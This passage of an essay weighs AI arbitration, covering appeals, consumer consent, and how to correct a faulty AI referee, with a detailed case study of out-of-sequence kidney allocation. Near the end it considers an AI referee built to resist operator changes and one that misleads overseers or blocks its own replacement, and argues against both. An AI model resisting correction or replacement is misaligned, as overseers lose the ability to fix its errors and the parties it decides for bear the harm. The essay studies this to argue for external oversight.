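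*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) offers a partial defence of stated reasoning, arguing that it can be faithful without mentioning every hint that affected the answer. The paper also shows that such omissions are hard to count. When people checked 100 cases, they found that an LLM meant to detect acknowledgements of a hint had caught only 31% of them.

The war-crimes experiment showed that human judges aren't always candid about their reasons either. But an AI, unlike a judge, can cheaply decide a case again with the names changed and no memory of the first hearing. A right to have the same model reread the same file without the suspect detail would help a losing party find hidden influences more than longer reasons would. The rules would also have to limit the number of rereadings.

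### What an appeal would have to add

Having the same AI reread a file can reveal bias or instability, but not an error it makes consistently, like GPT-4.1's in the car accident case. An appeal therefore needs a different decision-maker, preferably a person who forms a view of the file before seeing the AI's decision.

Allowing appeals to a human need not cancel out the savings from AI arbitration. Suppose an AI decision costs £10 and a human review costs £150. If losing parties appeal one case in ten, the average cost is £25 per dispute, a sixth of what it would cost to have a person decide each one.

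Appeals may favour the party with more practice. A garage with fifty disputes can appeal every loss, while a driver may not know that they can appeal. Charging the garage a fee, refunded only if its appeal succeeds, would discourage routine appeals, and the website could give drivers one free appeal.

### A consumer who never chose the arbitrator

Suppose Dana buys a £600 washing machine online. The shop's standard terms send every dispute to an AI arbitrator the shop chose, and rule out going to court. Dana learns about the AI only after the machine breaks and the shop refuses a refund.

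The AAA's tool is voluntary, and its published scope doesn't include consumer disputes. But Bloomberg Government reports that the AAA expects it to expand eventually into consumer and employment cases, and Quinn Emanuel notes that parties can agree to the tool before any dispute arises. Two companies can negotiate such a clause, but Dana could only accept it or shop elsewhere, where the terms may be the same.

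Her click is weak consent because it gave her no say in who decides, which is what the Quebec court thought consent protects. The shop did have a say, and it matters more with an AI than with people. If a shop sends its disputes to a panel of human arbitrators, some will be stricter than others. Choosing one AI fixes the decider's leanings for every dispute, and the shop, like the repair website, could first test several AIs on old complaints. The AI's operator also has a reason to keep the shop's business, so the operator fails the stake test.

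The argument for the clause is that without it, Dana may get no decision. Gorer expects cheaper arbitration to help individuals and small businesses who are now put off by the cost. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* adds that an AI could resolve many disputes quickly, freeing human arbitrators for more complex cases.

Even a noticeably biased arbitrator can be an improvement for someone with no other remedy. Suppose a careful human arbitrator would give Dana a 70% chance of winning, which makes her claim worth £420 on average, but the fees and lost time would cost her £450. She drops the claim. An AI that costs her £20 and leans toward the shop, cutting her chance to 50%, would still leave her £280 better off on average than if she dropped the claim. Shops would also have more reason to sell decent machines if customers could afford to complain.

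But the clause may be the reason she has no other remedy. If she could have taken the shop to a small claims court for £80, with the same 70% chance of winning as with the human arbitrator, going to court would have been worth £340 to her. The clause then costs her £60, and the shop gains from both the bias and her loss of access to an independent court.

A cheap award may also be worth less than it seems. *Will AI Arbitrators Work?* (2025), a Simple Justice post by an arbitrator who estimates having heard about 1,500 small claims in Manhattan, reports that a settlement was usually better than an award because the winner of an award still had to collect the money. Gorer also worries that high-value disputes may stay with human arbitrators while lower-value ones, like Dana's, go to an AI.

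Consumers are already challenging how they end up in arbitration, even without AI. Law360's *Arbitration Assoc. Wants Consumers' Monopoly Suit Tossed* reports on a proposed class action that accuses the AAA of monopolising consumer arbitration. The AAA replies that the consumers want to hold it liable for contracts it never entered into. An AI's operator could make the same argument to Dana, since her contract is with the shop.

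Requiring both sides to agree after a dispute arises would protect Dana from the clause, but the shop could then refuse and wait for her to give up. A better arrangement would bind the shop in advance and let Dana choose between the AI and a court once she has a complaint. She should also be able to reject the AI's decision and go to court, while the shop would have to honour it if she accepts. Somebody other than the shop would have to select the AI and pay its operator a fixed fee, because an operator whose pay rose with the number of buyers choosing it would have a reason to favour them.

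## Human override and the correction of faulty rules

An appeal can put one decision right. If the AI itself has a fault, somebody must also be able to change the AI, and a person who can change it for a good reason can usually change it for a bad one. This worry amounts to a short argument:

1. Parties can rely on a rule only if its operator cannot change it at will.
2. An AI that applies the rule badly has to be open to change.
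3. Therefore, the channel that lets the operator repair the AI also lets it favour someone.

The first premise holds for changes that are secret, backdated or aimed at one party. A driver who books a repair needs the website's current terms to govern that repair, but loses nothing if the website announces new terms for bookings from next month. Nasdaq retrains its waiting-time model every week, but investors can still rely on the limits, which Nasdaq cannot change without the regulator's approval.

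The second premise is hard to deny. GPT-4.1 got every Wyoming version of the car accident case wrong, and a firm commitment to that model would have made the error permanent. But the premise doesn't settle who should make the change or show that anyone needs the power to alter a particular verdict.

A correction to the US kidney waiting list left little room for favouritism. Hospitals used to estimate kidney function with formulas that included race. These made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were, so many of these patients started accruing waiting time too late. In January 2023, the national transplant network restored the lost waiting time. ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* reports a rise of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings for Black candidates, although the gains have since stalled. The correction moved other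 patients down the list, but it applied to everyone who met published criteria, so no official had to choose which patients to move up.

The argument's conclusion is therefore too strong. There is a great deal of room for favouritism when someone can change the result for one person, but little when they can only change the rule for everyone in the same position. US organ allocation has been a large-scale test of the power to change individual results.

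### Skipping the kidney list

When someone dies and donates a kidney, an algorithm ranks the compatible patients. The ranking depends mainly on waiting time, with extra priority for children, patients whose immune systems would reject most donors' kidneys, and patients near the donor. One of 56 regional procurement organisations then offers the kidney to the patients' transplant centres in that order. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the ranking rules, and a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees the network.

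A procurement organisation that fears a kidney will go to waste may leave the ranking and offer it to a centre that seems likely to take it. That centre can give it to any of its patients. The network calls this allocation out of sequence (AOOS). Centres that the organisation skips may never learn that there was a kidney for their patients, as Yu (2026) points out in the interview *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?*

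Wilkerson (2025), who chairs the network's working group on skipping, reports in *AOOS Workgroup Update* that the practice rose from about 1% in 2019 to about 18% in 2024 for all organs together. For kidneys alone, *Out-of-sequence placement of deceased donor kidneys is exacerbating inequities* reports that skipping accounted for 2.3% of deceased-donor transplants in 2020 and 15.8% in 2023. Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026), in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, counted 4,595 out-of-sequence kidney transplants in 2024, or 22.6%.

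*Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026) gives a lower share, 20.2%, for the year to October 2024. Its count of skipped kidneys is almost the same, at 4,589, but it divides that count by 22,762 rather than by the 20,854 transplants it reports for that year. Dividing by the number of transplants gives 22.0%, so the two studies nearly agree.

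Procurement organisations also began skipping much earlier in the list. Among kidneys allocated out of sequence, the median position at which skipping started fell from 466 in 2020 to 29 in 2024. In 2024, skipping had started by position 88 for three-quarters of these kidneys. Yu and colleagues note that a kidney that hasn't reached position 100 doesn't meet the commonly used definition of hard to place.

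### Who received the kidneys

Kidneys allocated out of order might be of lower quality than those allocated in order. To account for this, Yu and colleagues looked at 4,313 donors who had one kidney allocated in the proper order and the other out of order, since two kidneys from the same donor are usually of similar quality.

| | Kidney given in order | Kidney given out of order |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's median position on the list | 9 | 462 |
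| Recipient had private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Recipient had a college degree | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| Recipient was Black | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| Recipient had not yet needed dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Median years on dialysis, for the others | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Median hours the kidney spent on ice | 19.4 | 24.1 |

The difference in dialysis time is expected, because the ranking rewards waiting and skipping ignores the ranking. The differences in insurance and education are more troubling, since neither is part of the ranking. The figures don't show that anyone set out to favour wealthier patients, though the effect on the people skipped is the same whatever the intent. A surgeon with a few hours to fill a slot may pick someone who is fairly healthy, has up-to-date tests and answers the phone, and such patients may be better insured.

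The pairs also cast doubt on the reason for skipping. If a procurement organisation needs a centre that will accept a donor's second kidney, the centre that has just accepted the first is an obvious one to ask. In 2024, only 14.8% of the second kidneys went to the same centre as the first, and the others typically travelled further. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a centre may not want to take the same risk twice, and that the records don't show when only one of a donor's kidneys is damaged. The kidney given out of order was the right kidney in 57.7% of pairs, and surgeons often prefer the left because its vein is longer. These points could explain some of the skipping, but probably not a seventeenfold rise in such cases in four years.

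### Whether skipping saved kidneys

The overall figures give little evidence that skipping rescues kidneys that would otherwise have gone to waste, a benefit that could still make it worthwhile. The share of recovered kidneys that nobody received rose to 29.3% in 2024 (Lentine, Smith and colleagues, *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*). Lynch (2025), in *HRSA Feedback on the OPTN’s Proposed AOOS Remediation Plan*, quotes a finding that procurement organisations which increased their skipping between 2020 and 2023 did not see a matching change in waste.

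This evidence is weaker than it looks, because procurement organisations were also recovering more kidneys from older and sicker donors, and waste might have risen even more without skipping. Yu and colleagues found that patients and their transplants survived about equally well in the two groups they compared. This shows that the kidneys were good enough to use, but not whether someone higher on the list would have taken them in time.

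The period when skipping declined is more informative. According to He and colleagues, skipping fell from 20.2% to 16.8% in the year to October 2025, while the share of recovered kidneys that reached a patient rose from 69.7% to 72.0%. Skipping fell for all but the lowest-quality kidneys, where it stayed at around 30%. One would expect this pattern if procurement organisations were giving up the skips that were hardest to justify.

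But the network had changed its quality score at the start of that year, and federal pressure on procurement organisations grew during the year, so the effects are hard to separate. These organisations also recovered about 1,200 fewer kidneys, and the total number of transplants fell slightly. If they had stopped recovering the least promising kidneys, the share used would have risen even without the drop in skipping. Still, the drop in skipping did not lead to an obvious surge in waste.

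### The organisations' defence

The Association of Organ Procurement Organizations (AOPO, 2025) calls skipping a "rescue pathway". It says that centres had refused each kidney saved this way an average of more than 200 times, and that the 8,570 kidneys that went unused in 2023 had been offered more than 26 million times, or about 3,000 times each. These figures are compatible with a median switch at position 29, because a few kidneys with thousands of refusals can raise the average, and refusals can continue after skipping starts.

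The association also blames conflicting federal policies, which push its members to recover more organs while discouraging transplant centres from using the difficult ones. A researcher interviewed by Glasgow (2025), in *Designing a Better Allocation System for ‘Out of Sequence’ Deceased Donor Organs*, similarly notes that the government can shut down a procurement organisation whose donation and transplant rates are too low compared with its peers. An organisation that follows the list and loses the kidney therefore risks being shut down.

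I find this part of the defence persuasive. Ashlagi and Roth add in *Out of Sequence Offers* that a kidney deteriorates while centres consider it, so efficiency sometimes depends on quickly reaching a patient who will accept. Critics of current practice mostly agree that some fast route is necessary. But the need for speed doesn't explain why skipping should start at position 29, or why the organisation should choose which centre benefits.

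### What regulators did in 2025 and 2026

The law has an exception for organs that would otherwise be wasted. In February 2025, HRSA told the network that only transplant centres, not procurement organisations, could use it, for example when the intended patient turns out to be too ill for surgery. But AOPO maintains that the network had permitted skipping for years, so the organisations and their overseer disagreed about what the rule had been.

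In July 2025, Lynch, who headed HRSA's organ transplant branch, wrote that there should be "no acceptable threshold for non-compliance". Lynch also told the network to stop working on new fast-track policies until it could show how they would interact with widespread rule-breaking. In August, the government launched a public dashboard, which showed skipping in 15.2% of allocations for all organs in June, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*.

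According to board minutes in OPTN (2026), skipping had declined further by April 2026, and the network had drafted criteria for kidneys that may need a faster route. It had also agreed on what counts as an "offer" and would require an electronic record of each one. Several other parts of the reform were unfinished or on hold, so HRSA had restricted the informal route well before a formal one was ready. HRSA took a risk with donated kidneys, although the figures to October 2025 suggest it did not go badly.

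### A biased referee with 500 cases pending

The repair website faces a similar choice when its LLM turns out to have a fault. Suppose an audit finds that the LLM favours statements with headings and bullet points, which garages use far more than drivers. The bias changes one verdict in 20, always against the driver. The remedy is to convert both statements to plain text before the LLM reads them. But 500 disputes are pending, with about £500 at stake in each, so the bias would cost 25 drivers a total of £12,500, and nobody knows in advance which drivers they would be.

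#### Changing only later cases

The website could correct the LLM only for disputes that begin after an announced date. This protects people who planned around the old rule. This policy would be right if the fault lay in the published terms, such as an emergency exception that proved too generous, because garages had relied on those terms when they did the work.

That policy is wrong for the formatting bias. Garages may rely on the terms, but no garage is entitled to benefit from the LLM's bias toward bullet points. The correction makes the LLM apply the announced rule better, so the website should use it in all 500 disputes.

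The operator could exploit this distinction. Under pressure from garages, it could call the website's demand for phone records a "fault" and drop it halfway through the pending cases. Someone other than the operator therefore has to decide whether a change repairs the LLM or rewrites the rule.

#### Approval by several bodies

The website could let a panel make that decision, with one member chosen by garages, one by drivers, and a third whom both sides accept. Two votes should be enough, because requiring unanimity would let the garages' member preserve a bias that helps garages.

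Approval takes time, and 500 people would have to wait for it. The transplant network complained that repeated reviews by HRSA could delay its plan to reduce skipping. A panel also provides little protection if someone above it can ignore it. In a February letter to HRSA and the network, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and other patient groups said that a unanimous expert committee on lungs appeared to have been overruled, and asked how its advice had informed the decision.

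#### Narrow emergency powers

The website needs a way to prevent further harm while the panel deliberates. It could be allowed to suspend rulings for up to 14 days, but not to decide disputes itself. The power to suspend rulings is much harder to abuse than the power to make them, though a delay can still help a garage that is holding a driver's money.

Kidneys cannot wait 14 days, so an emergency power to skip patients has to specify who comes next. The safest version would set out both when the organisation may leave the usual order and what order replaces it. If the network had allowed skipping only after position 100, at least three-quarters of the kidneys allocated out of order in 2024 would not yet have qualified when the skipping began. After that position, the organisation could use a second published ranking to offer the kidney to patients whose centres had agreed beforehand to take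 difficult kidneys. *Fixing a Mismatch* suggests something similar for older kidneys, which would go first to older patients nearby. This would let surgeons openly make a match that many of them already prefer.

The trigger for an override must depend on something an auditor can check. When the US organ transplant network considered a faster route for kidneys, its data experts objected that nobody could reliably tell how long a kidney had been on ice when an organisation first offered it out of order. They concluded that the policy "would not be auditable" (OPTN, 2025). An emergency power should also expire unless it proves useful. US law already requires experimental allocation policies to have a research design and a plan for collecting data, as OPTN (2024) pointed out to HRSA.

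#### Public logs

The website should publish a log of what the fault was, when it found the fault, which disputes it reran and how many verdicts changed in each direction. If it had rerun only 60 of the 500, all involving garages that were threatening to leave, readers could see the pattern in the log.

Kidney records show how such a log can fail. Procurement organisations have standard codes for skipping a patient, but they can also choose "other" and type a reason. *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation leads to underrecognition* found that 12% of out-of-sequence kidney transplants in 2023 were recorded this way, two-thirds of them by five organisations. Anyone who counted only the standard codes would have missed these transplants.

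People can also change log entries afterwards. HRSA (2025) described what happens when a centre accepts a kidney for one patient and then gives it to another. The procurement organisation typically changes the first patient's "yes" to "no", and the final data keep only the latest answer, so the centre appears to have refused a kidney that it had accepted for that patient. A log should add corrections without deleting the original entries, and a published code, like those used to seal auction bids, can expose any later change.

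Privacy limits how much a log can reveal. HRSA doesn't publish its reports on individual procurement organisations, because an organisation may have handled only one liver in a month, so readers might identify the patient. The website could publish totals and show each party the full entry for its own dispute.

Someone also has to act on problems found in the log. For years, staff reviewed organ allocations every month and asked procurement organisations to explain themselves. HRSA's *Notice of Change in Monthly Routine Allocation Review* acknowledges that this did not lead to meaningful action against rule-breaking. HRSA replaced the reviews with the dashboard and automated compliance reports, which are better at finding patterns but don't trigger penalties by themselves.

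#### Appeal to someone else

An outside reviewer could reconsider individual verdicts, which would catch errors that the formatting fix misses and wouldn't depend on the website admitting a fault. But if only one driver in five appeals, just five of the 25 will get their money back. The website would have to tell all 500 drivers about the bias, or they wouldn't know to appeal. Patients whom a procurement organisation skips are worse off, because they rarely find out, and by the time they could appeal, the kidney has gone to someone else.

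The website could combine these measures by suspending the 500 rulings, asking the panel to confirm that the change is a repair, and then rerunning every dispute once under the corrected system. Each new verdict would stand, whichever side it helped, subject to appeal.

If 2,000 disputes had already been closed, the same bias would have cost about 100 drivers a total of £50,000. Taking the money back from garages would reopen settlements they had every reason to think were final. It would be fairer for the website to compensate the drivers itself, because it chose the LLM and could have tested it. Having to pay would also give the website a reason to look for faults early.

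### Who should hold the operator to its promise

The website could instead build the commitment into the AI by using an LLM trained to reject any change to its instructions once a dispute had begun. Such an LLM would resist the false note that a driver's complaint is baseless, but it would also resist the instruction to remove the bullet points, because the operator makes both changes in the middle of a case. An LLM that favors bullet points may well also conclude that removing them is unfair to the garage.

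An AI that misled its overseers or blocked its own replacement to keep a promise would also be protecting its own mistakes. Nobody could correct it, and the damage would grow with the importance of its decisions. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution covers its general-access Claude models. In it, the company asks Claude to generally put safety first when its aims conflict, because today's models may be mistaken or have flawed values without knowing it. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development.

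This doesn't oblige an AI referee to write whatever its operator wants. It could openly decline to produce a ruling it considers corrupt and leave the website free to replace it. Unlike sabotage, this keeps people in control. But the website could then switch to a model that complies, so refusal offers little protection unless someone outside the website learns of it.

The commitment is better placed in law and procedure. A contract can fix the terms and the model, a panel can approve repairs, and a court or regulator can penalise the website for bypassing them. The LLM then stays fully open to correction, but the website may correct it only in the permitted ways. This arrangement doesn't rely on the LLM being right about which changes are legitimate. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* supports this arrangement in general terms. It argues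 that institutions have to manage misalignment continuously and let affected people contest decisions. The paper also warns that the people most affected by a system often have the least access to ways of correcting it, which is true of patients skipped on a waiting list.

One objection is that the operator may control the law and the procedure too. The website writes its own terms, and could appoint a friendly panel and pay the outside reviewer. Organ allocation makes this objection harder to dismiss, because skipping rose from 1% to 18% despite a legal ranking, a compliance committee and a federal overseer. The overseer, HRSA, went years without evaluating its contractor and began catching up on overdue evaluations in March 2025, according to *Organ Transplantation*, a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

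The procedures helped to expose the skipping, though they did not prevent it. Procurement organisations had to record their skipping in the network's national data. They could obscure or alter some entries, but independent researchers could still use the data to show how common skipping had become. Reporters also asked questions, and AOPO complains that HRSA acted only after The New York Times did. Skipping declined once outsiders could see it and officials faced pressure to respond. A website is easier to restrain than a national agency because it doesn't run the courts. At a minimum, someone it neither appoints nor pays must be able to read the records and impose a penalty.

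Procedure may offer little protection where the operator is a government that also controls the courts and the press. An AI that resists its overseers probably wouldn't be a safeguard there either, because such a government would also choose the AI and how to train it, and would be unlikely to choose one that resisted.
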